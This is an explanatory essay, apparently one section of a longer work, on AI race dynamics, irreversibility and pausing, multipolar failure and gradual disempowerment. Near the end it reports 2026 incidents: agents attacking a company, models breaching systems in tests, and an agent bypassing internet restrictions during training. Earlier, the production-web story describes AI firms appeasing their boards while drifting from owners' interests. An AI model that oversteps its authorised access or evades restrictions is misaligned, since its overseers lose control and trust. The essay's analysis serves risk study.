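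The criterion may also be inconclusive if people disagree about whether the gamble creates anything of value. In a variation on the pillow story, Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and that cutting it open would therefore do the public a service worth $100. The bet then creates value under Bob's beliefs but destroys it under Joe's. In cases like this, Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend that the authorities leave the market alone. That is a reasonable default for bets between investors but less suitable for decisions that could kill people, because one confident optimist may be enough to make the criterion inconclusive.

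These tests also fail to detect errors that everybody shares. If both developers in version B thought the chance of ruin was 1%, joint speed would pass the no-betting test and be belief-neutral superior for both. But if the real chance were 5%, joint speed would be worth 7.35 to each, compared with 10 from joint caution.

### A machine that settles the bet

A designer could build an AI system that takes both sides' beliefs into account instead of overruling either side. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who build one machine to act for both of them. The parties disagree even though each knows what the other believes. Critch looks for policies that are Pareto optimal (that is, efficient) when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

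Critch proves that under any such policy, the machine must always choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability that party 1 assigned to those observations in advance, given what the machine did. E₁[U₁ | o] is party 1's expected utility from now on, according to its own beliefs. The machine therefore gives more priority to whichever party better predicted what the machine observed.

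This happens because each party cares most about the futures it thinks likely when bargaining over the design. Both expect to gain if the machine favours each party in the futures that party expects. Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A machine that gives the parties fixed weights can't achieve this. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

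The two developers could use a similar arrangement to avoid their race. Suppose they stay cautious and bet 5 on a harmless test of whose system is better. If each is also 80% confident of winning the test, each expects 8 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 11, which is more than the 10 it expects from the race. Switching from the race to this bet also passes the no-betting test, since both developers would still gain from the switch at 50–50 odds. So if they can find a less harmful way to bet, the race is inefficient even by their own conflicting beliefs.

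The arrangement works less well if the decisive evidence is the catastrophe itself. Critch gives the example of Alice, who is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob, who is 80% sure that they won't. Alice asks the machine to put her values first if they appear, and Bob gets the same in return if they don't. This is a good deal for Alice only if the machine can still do something for her after they appear.

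Suppose instead that the machine repeats an operation. Alice thinks each repetition has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and Bob thinks 1%. They start with equal weights. If extinction happens the first time, Alice's weight becomes ten times Bob's, but nobody is left to benefit. If nothing goes wrong, Alice's share of the weight falls to 28% after ten operations and 13% after twenty. Even if Alice is right about the danger, there is a 35% chance that the first ten operations go well and she loses influence.

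Critch's theorem still holds in this case, but Alice has no reason to value a promise of priority after extinction. She should bargain for a larger starting weight, a payment in advance or a veto. As Critch notes, Pareto optimality doesn't determine how the parties should share control.

Alice's position is better if smaller accidents come before the catastrophe. If she had thought a particular near miss 50% likely and Bob had thought it 10% likely, its occurrence would raise her weight fivefold relative to his while the machine could still change course.

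### Whose probabilities count

Critch gives a practical reason to respect people's own beliefs. Companies or states that dislike a shared system's policy can build their own systems and compete. Overruling their beliefs might therefore cause the race the designer hoped to prevent.

An outside judge may also have no better estimate of the risk than the parties do. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler know of no objective way to measure even the probability that oil will cost more than $100 next year. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that rational people may start from different assumptions. They describe their criterion as paternalistic and intend it for cases where the authorities know, for example from psychological evidence, that some beliefs are distorted.

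But probabilities aren't simply a matter of taste, since people debate them and try to change each other's minds, as Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point out. The case for deferring to the developers' beliefs is also much weaker when outsiders share the risk, because not everyone who bears it has consented.

Informed people disagree widely about the risk from AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median for superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as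 extinction. Both studies are older than today's most capable systems, and the people who chose to take part may not be typical.

A gap this large can reverse a decision. In version B with ten outsiders, joint speed gives a higher total than joint caution only if the chance of ruin is below about 0.45%. If, for illustration, we treat the tournament's two medians as estimates for a single round, joint speed is slightly better by the superforecasters' figure and much worse by the experts', so the belief-neutral criterion ranks neither option above the other.

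Averaging the two estimates would favour caution unless the superforecasters received more than 97% of the weight. But the theorem on averaging doesn't determine the weights or whose estimates to include. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers a planner who has to choose a belief while worrying that the individuals' beliefs are all misspecified. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, which limits the natural solution of giving more weight to people with good forecasting records.

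## Whether expected-value reasoning handles irreversible choices

When nobody can tell whose estimate of a risk is right, people can sometimes wait for better evidence. The formula for expected social welfare has no separate term for irreversibility, and economists who study irreversible choices don't add one. Instead, they list the decisions in order, specify what people will know at each stage, and calculate expected social welfare for the whole sequence.

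Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied irreversible choices such as developing a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. If people expect to learn more about that value, leaving the land alone is worth more than a calculation that ignores this learning would suggest. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together.

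### An example with two periods

Suppose society can deploy a technology now, in the next period or never. A safe technology yields 10 in each period of use. There is a 10% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but costs 120 in the second, and nobody can recall it. Deploying now is worth

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = 7.

Never deploying is worth nothing, so an analyst who compares only these two options will recommend deployment. But suppose researchers will know by the second period whether the technology is harmful. Society can wait until then and deploy only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

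Suppose that deploying a technology now gains 10 in the first period but loses 120 if the technology is harmful, which has a 10% chance. The expected loss is 12, so waiting is better by 2. Expected-value reasoning favors waiting whenever the expected loss exceeds the benefit given up, without risk aversion or a special rule such as maximin.

| Assumption changed | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting |
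|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 |
| The harm costs 80 | 11 | 9 |
| The technology yields 13 in the first period | 10 | 9 |
| Only deployment reveals the harm | 7 | 0 |
| Research detects a harmful technology 70% of the time | 7 | 5.4 |
| A rival deploys now anyway | 7 | −3 |

If the harm is 80, the expected loss falls to 8 and, by the same reasoning, deploying at once is better, even though the chance of harm is still 10%. The probability matters just as much. At 3%, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament, waiting would be better only if the loss were above 333. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the threshold rises to about 2,600. Even with the prospect of learning, the choice still depends on how likely ruin is and how bad it would be, and both are disputed.

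In the basic example, waiting is worth 9 if information arrives and nothing if it doesn't, so the quasi-option value is 9. (Without information, deploying in the second period would be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so society would never deploy.) *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is only 2 here because a society that expected to learn nothing would deploy now and get 7.

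### When better information favours caution

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition under which the prospect of learning favours restraint, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) restate it in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. The condition concerns how much an extra unit of the risky activity today would change the best future people could achieve after learning. If that change is a concave function of the belief they will then hold, better information reduces the best amount of activity today, and if it is convex, better information increases it. This is because better information spreads beliefs out towards certainty, and a concave function has a lower average when its input is more spread out.

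In the example, let p be the probability of harm as people estimate it in the second period. If they have already deployed, their expected payoff in that period is 10 − 130p. If they have waited, they can deploy if that amount is positive and otherwise get zero. Early deployment therefore makes no difference to the second period when p is below 1/13, and changes its value by 10 − 130p when p is higher. This change is a concave function of p. With no new information, p stays at 0.1 and the change is −3, which is outweighed by the first period's gain of 10. With full information, p becomes 0 or 1 and the change averages −12, which outweighs that gain.

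The same holds for any all-or-nothing choice in which deploying leaves nothing more to decide and the information arrives either way. When the choice is a matter of degree, the effect can reverse. Gollier and colleagues model people who consume a possibly toxic substance in two periods and suffer damage in the second period proportional to their accumulated exposure. Their examples include asbestos and carbon dioxide emissions.

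Better science has two opposite effects in this model. People can consume more now, because they will be able to cut back if the news is bad. But adjusting their later exposure in response to the news also makes the future riskier as seen from today, which is a reason to consume less now. Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence here means the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain.

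For the utility functions Weitzman used in his dismal theorem, this condition requires η, the measure of risk aversion, to be below 1. When η is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out, so the prospect of better science doesn't change how much of the suspect substance to consume today. When η is 2, that prospect is a reason to consume more today. Expecting to know more later is therefore not always a reason for restraint. But this result applies less to extinction, because consumers in the model can limit the damage by cutting back in the second period.

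### Learning from time and learning from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, regardless of what anyone built. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. If only deployment reveals the harm, a society that waits learns nothing by the second period, so waiting has no value.

A small trial may then be better than either option. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals the harm just as reliably and does a tenth of the damage. It is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 8.8, almost as much as waiting when information arrives by itself. But a trial cannot reveal dangers that appear only when systems are more capable or more numerous than those in the trial.

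*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) applies independent learning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which do more damage the more capable it is. If it does have them, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

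The planner in this model becomes more optimistic as time passes without bad news. For example, suppose the planner initially puts the probability of a disaster at 10%, and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a rate of 5% a year. After 20 quiet years, the planner's estimate falls to about 4%. The planner is risk-neutral but still adopts the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

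If the possible damage is large, faster growth in the new technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Suppose the new technology is now 25% more productive than the old one, which improves by 2% a year. People discount the future at 5% a year, and each sector that adopts the new technology faces a 0.25% annual risk of a disaster it can't escape. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, a sector should adopt it as long as the damage after a disaster would be less than about 2.1 times the technology's output there. If it improves by 4% a year, the limit falls to about 1.5 times.

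This happens because the damage in a trapped sector grows along with the technology, while a short delay costs little if most of the benefits are far in the future. (Faster growth also widens the productivity gap between the technologies, which can bring adoption forward for a while.)

Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each sector can correct this. Where such taxes aren't feasible, a government can still improve the outcome by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

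Acemoglu and Lensman's model is a good counterexample to the claim that cost-benefit reasoning must favour speed. But the disaster in the model is a loss of output, after which the economy continues. The disaster's timing also doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so a cautious society can discover the danger while suffering little damage. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation, one of their examples, but less so for losing control of a system that nobody has built yet.

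*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by waiting and by scaling up. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does from a good technology or suffers less from a bad one. The regulator works out the path it would choose given its own information and forbids the firm to exceed it, adjusting this cap as new evidence arrives.

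Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee over everything the firm might know and all the preferences the model allows. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, if it chooses to stay below the cap, its reasons would also persuade society. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), where people learn only by developing the technology, the best guarantee came from a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. In both models the worst case concerns the firm, and the regulator still averages over whether the technology is good or bad.

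Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They have a fair point about learning by doing, but a good outcome is weak evidence that a precaution was unnecessary. In the two-period example, waiting is the right choice even though the technology turns out to be safe nine times out of ten.

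### How much a pause teaches

The basic example assumes that researchers are certain to find any harm. Suppose instead that they detect a harmful technology with probability d and never raise a false alarm. Waiting, and then deploying if they find nothing, is worth 9 − 12 × (1 − d). This is more than 7 only if d is above about 83%.

For AI, much depends on the corresponding figure for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, keeps the 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe from his illustrative model of racing laboratories. Existing systems are dangerous for every month that people use them, and each advance to a stronger system adds a danger of its own. Safety research reduces both. The value of pausing for a month is

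m × A − w,

where m is the rate at which research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the current system. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. (Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, on which a 75% risk is 1.386.) A month's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By month 16 the value is negative, because the current system is already dangerous and there is little left ahead for new knowledge to protect.

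In the same scenario, pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research lowers the risk to 15%. A later pause can lower the risk more. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learned early on became useless, the best time to start the pause would be around month 9.

Slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research produces no useful knowledge. Gan considers a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves less for improving capabilities. The rule would then add about 5 percentage points to the risk by prolonging exposure. An early one-year pause would still reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the laboratory would pass through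 the later, more dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if advancing faster made each step more dangerous.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Gan examines what a regulator could guarantee without knowing this. In his scenario, the regulator wants to keep the whole industry's monthly risk below about 5% and delay progress by no more than a year. No policy can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as he assumes.

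### What delay can lose

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, because people die in the meantime of diseases that a new technology might have cured. An analyst can count preventing these deaths as part of the first-period benefit, and in the example any first-period benefit above 12 makes immediate deployment better than waiting.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly at first and pause briefly before full deployment. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the timetable further. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His argument depends partly on how soon medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, because people alive today would lose less by waiting if such treatments came soon.

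A rival can also remove the option of avoiding harm by waiting. Suppose a second developer deploys the technology now, and any harm affects everyone to the same extent whether one developer deploys or both do. The first developer still learns in the second period whether the technology is harmful, but it can no longer avoid the harm. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, while deploying alongside the rival is worth 7.

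If both developers wait, each gets 9, and neither would gain by deploying first. As in the discounted two-developer game, there is a good equilibrium and a bad one. A developer should wait only if it thinks its rival has less than a one-in-six chance of deploying. Gollier and Treich (2003) are similarly pessimistic about precaution in general. They identify conditions under which precaution is efficient, but explain why it is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global.

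How long a leader can safely wait depends on how fast others catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. Restraint in one country can even raise the risk for the world, because some limits slow the leader late in the takeoff, when catching up gives its rival very capable systems too.

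If both countries pause, each keeps the option to wait only as long as it can respond in time to secret cheating by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time in which a cheating country could catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and each country has to spend more and more on monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months. Matched safety research in both countries would extend that period to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to almost 32. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The project's plan includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these periods.

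### Who learns, and who can still act

Expected-value reasoning can include all of these possibilities, so irreversibility alone is not a good reason to abandon it. An analyst who recommends deployment because 7 is more than 0 has left out an option, which is a mistake under ordinary expected-value reasoning. But the list of options and the assumptions about what people will learn have to come from outside the theory. Someone has to judge whether evidence will come from research or only from use, and whether it will come before the harm.

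The decision also depends on who gets the evidence and who bears the harm. Suppose a developer in the example keeps all the earnings but bears only a twentieth of the harm. Deploying now is worth 10 + 9 − 0.6 = 18.4 to the developer and waiting is worth 9, so the developer will not wait for research that society would want to see first. A regulator could require the developer to wait, but would then need access to the results.

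People can learn about the risk of extinction in time to act only from indirect evidence, such as tests, theory and smaller accidents. Two people who agree on the probability of extinction and on how bad it would be can still disagree about whether to wait for this evidence. Expecting it to be informative gives one of them a reason to wait, while the other, who expects to learn little, may see only the drawbacks of delay.

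## Whether competition can ruin humanity when each AI serves its owner

A developer may be unable to wait for evidence about a danger if its rivals won't wait either. In the race models described earlier, disaster strikes when somebody's AI system goes wrong. Some researchers think competition could destroy humanity even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, while others expect loyal systems to help their owners avoid such an outcome. The best-known exchange on the subject took place under a post that Critch published in March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one.)

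### The production web

Critch's story begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. The firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

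At first people benefit, because goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove in court that the firms do harm. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

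Two other versions end the same way as the first. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead and anyone who wanders off will catch up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than turning back a single walker. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not change where the economy is heading. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as give each system strong preferences against human extinction.

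The three versions illustrate robustness but are weak evidence for it, because Critch chose each ending. His argument depends on whether competitive pressure would still drive the firms once their owners could see it was killing them.

### A bargaining failure or disloyal machines

Paul Christiano asked why any of these firms would maximise production if it was loyal to its shareholders. A loyal firm would also automate fully and trade efficiently, but it would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

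Critch replied with an account of how boards might lose control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch calls the result a bargaining failure between the boards.

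Version A of the two-developer game has this structure if caution means keeping the meetings and speed means dropping them. A perfectly loyal AI that looked one round ahead would recommend speed whatever the rival did, and if both boards followed that advice, each would get 6.82 instead of 10. So loyal AIs don't by themselves prevent competition from leaving both owners worse off.

In the comment that described the automated chief executive, Critch also argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that tiny shortfalls add up over a million decisions. Christiano agreed that it comes in degrees but thought the automated chief executive was plainly misaligned. In his view, a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He said the systems in the story know of actions that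 would be much better for their owners and don't care.

Critch and Christiano agree that the systems at the end of the story neglect their owners, but they disagree about the cause. Another commenter suggested that the cause depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could realign the system in a couple of days, it was already nearly aligned, and competition caused most of the harm. If realigning it would take much of the effort that went into training it, alignment was never solved. Christiano's reading fits the original story better, because Critch describes the firms' true objectives there as opaque networks of parameters tuned to produce good business results.

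One comment suggests a version of Critch's argument in which every AI obeys its owner. A company can raise its share price in ways that poison its own shareholders. If each firm's AI maximises the share price as instructed, and each shareholder breathes the pollution of thousands of firms, everyone can lose. The pollution is an ordinary externality, which a government could tax or ban if it still controlled the firms.

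### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano's other main argument is that preserving human values costs too little to put anyone out of business. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while someone who also spends money on human welfare reinvests 95%. Christiano said the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

If wealth grows in proportion to saving, he overstated the loss. The second owner's wealth grows at 95/99, or about 96%, of the average rate. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power 0.96), so their share has fallen to about 69% of its original size. They would lose half their share if they saved about 91.5%.

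The result is much less comfortable if keeping human control costs more than 4% of the growth rate.

| Part of the growth rate given up | Owner's wealth after 10,000-fold growth | Owner's share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6,900 times as large | 69% |
| 10% | 4,000 times as large | 40% |
| 25% | 1,000 times as large | 10% |
| 50% | 100 times as large | 1% |

Even the owner in the bottom row becomes 100 times richer, so a falling share needn't kill anyone. It becomes dangerous if richer rivals can seize property, win a war or use up things that nobody owns, like the oxygen in the production web. Christiano saw war and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways for this kind of competition to do harm. He added that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than the difference in his example.

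Human control could put a firm at a much larger disadvantage than Christiano's 4% if people have to review decisions. Suppose an AI takes ten days to prepare a plan and the firm's board takes one day to review it. The review adds 10% to the total time. If the AI gets faster and needs only an hour, but the review still takes 24 hours, the firm takes 25 times as long as a rival with no review. In markets where the fastest firm wins every contract, even a slightly slower firm might win nothing. Christiano would answer that people don't need to review every decision an aligned system makes, so these delays come from poor alignment. That is right in principle, but owners can't safely skip the reviews until they have good reason to trust the system.

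Critch accepted that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but argued that the danger comes early. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares only about efficiency and power. This subculture makes its host more productive, so the other culture copies it to keep up. The two subcultures cooperate well because they share a simple goal, and they eventually overwhelm the cultures that created them. Critch borrowed part of this argument from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who had suggested that groups with unified values might outcompete groups with mixed ones.

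Christiano asked for a concrete example of such cooperation. He argued that if American and Chinese widget makers shared their methods freely, each would do worse than a firm that sold its methods, and competition would eliminate the firms that shared. He saw no reason why the widget industries would cooperate with each other better than the two countries could. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this doesn't explain why they would join forces against their owners. He had mentioned a more plausible mechanism earlier in the exchange, which is that firms can bargain about production more easily than about human values. For example, two firms can agree on a price in a second, whereas an agreement to protect the air needs almost everyone to take part.

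### Advisers who could arrange a truce

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, agreed that AI systems loyal to different users might interact in a Pareto-inefficient way. But she argued that if people can build an AI that serves its owner, they can ask it to design AI systems that cooperate. She added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She called it plausible that solving alignment for one owner at a time would also solve cooperation.

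Her argument works best if the loyal systems arrive before the damage is done. A company under pressure to deploy next month won't wait for its AI to invent a trustworthy treaty, and its rivals would need some way to verify that their own systems could rely on it. Carl Shulman, whose work with Elliott Thornley on government spending came up earlier, also thought that smart, aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation, but he thought the more important coordination problems arise before that, between the people developing AI.

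Shulman's own argument against the production web was that governments would have the motive and the power to stop it. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. These states already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders that unregulated AI was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, who would then have a strong personal reason to stop it. The leaders would be few enough to reach a deal, and their countries could slow down while staying ahead of smaller powers.

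Version B supports part of this. When ruin ends the game and δ is 0.99, each developer gets 1,000 from permanent joint caution and 360 from joint speed, so an honest adviser would tell both that they want the same thing. Each should choose permanent caution if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to do so. Having few parties helps a great deal. If the same threshold applied to the chance that every rival in a group is cautious, and each rival independently had a 90% chance of being cautious, a leader should choose caution with seven rivals but not with eight.

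Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also said the situation could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. One reason to take this exception seriously, given in a comment on the LessWrong post *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, is that anyone can easily modify an open-source model with good values so that it just follows its user's intentions.

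In 2021, Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom until humanity died out this century, and a chance of about 3% or less that a single power would take over. He said both figures had fallen considerably over the previous three years. These are one researcher's estimates from before the public release of ChatGPT, so they are of little use today.

Shulman thought competitive pressure was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. But he also thought that reasonably good alignment would eliminate most of the risk.

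### Delegating war to a loyal but unskilled machine

Another commenter answered Shulman with a story in which no machine is disloyal:

1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are very good at them.
2. The systems recommend automatic commitments to retaliate. They sincerely believe these are the best strategy and won't lead to disaster, and they convince their leaders.
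3. An incident triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. The leaders may also think that taking back control in the middle of a war would put them at a decisive disadvantage.
4. The systems are poor at bargaining and unsure how determined the other side is, so they keep fighting until humanity is extinct or civilisation can't recover.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should be able to forecast that risk reasonably well. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system excel at many other tasks and wrongly conclude that it was good at this one, especially if competition left little time to check. Leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

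The reply is convincing on this point because skill at one task is poor evidence of skill at another that offers little feedback. Programmers can test an AI's code thousands of times a day, but nobody has a record of AI systems managing nuclear crises. Shulman's objection is stronger against the assumption that governments would delegate everything to AI, since they can keep people in charge of nuclear launches while automating much else.

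That restraint would put armed forces at a disadvantage in conventional fighting, where speed matters. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that armed forces don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions but may feel forced to. He cites Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how to respond if competitors adopt machines that make worse decisions faster. Scharre warns of "flash wars" that escalate as suddenly as a stock market crash and that nobody can stop.

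How likely such wars are depends partly on why states fight when both would do better to settle, which has its own theory. The story shows that a loyal AI, one that shares its owner's aims, can still ruin everyone through poor judgement.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after human interests. The protection people get from votes and property may weaken too, because firms can use their growing economic power to influence politics and culture. People could lose their influence permanently even if no AI system seizes power or plots with others.

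This account avoids Christiano's question about why shareholders lose out, because many people own few shares or none. Coles and Hammond's earlier example of 100 farmers shows how this could happen. Fifty of them owned no land, and twenty of those starved because there wasn't enough work. Now suppose the landowners have machines that can do a month's farm work for a tenth of a unit of food. A landless farmer can't charge more than a machine costs, so even two months of work would earn at most 0.2 units, and survival takes 1. All fifty landless farmers starve, even though every machine does exactly what its owner wants and the outcome is Pareto efficient.

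In the example, the people who own nothing die and the owners end up better off, so humanity does not go extinct. Saving everyone would take 50 of the 160 units of food, but only a tiny share of output in an economy that had grown 10,000-fold. Whether the people without property survive depends on whether they still have the political power to get that share.

Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, denies that alignment would solve the problem. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, he imagines an AI that does what its owner intends and tells the owner that it can build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned. Despite the warning, an owner with fast-moving rivals might accept the risk. If owners accepted five such offers, the chance that all five successors were aligned would be about 59%. Krueger adds that the problem would be important even if alignment would solve it, because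 nobody can assume that alignment will be solved.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found something like Krueger's model reasonable but asked why the competing groups couldn't both survive. His question is close to Christiano's point about shares. A careful group that grows more slowly can still live well, unless the faster group attacks it or ruins something that both need.

Critics of such arguments also point to treaties that machines could enforce. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new system whose overriding task is to uphold an agreement between the two countries. If alignment is solved, such coordination may be easier than most of what people expect from superintelligence. But each country would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the design, and human influence might decline before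 such a system existed.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Several events in 2026 bear on Critch's prediction that leading developers would fail to make the bargain. In February Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles Critch's account of a board that loosens its own safeguards because of its rivals.

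Developers did pause some training later in the year. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached other organisations' systems during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

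In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI would pause the remaining training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

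The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for safety reasons in the middle of a race, but much weaker evidence that companies can bargain. Each company was responding to systems that had disobeyed it, so stopping was in its own interest, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, only days after OpenAI's September pause. A better test of Critch's claim would be whether a company whose systems behaved well would slow down on condition that its rivals did too. The incidents also show that developers haven't yet ensured that each AI serves its owner, the condition on which the whole 2021 exchange depended.

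On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed the call.

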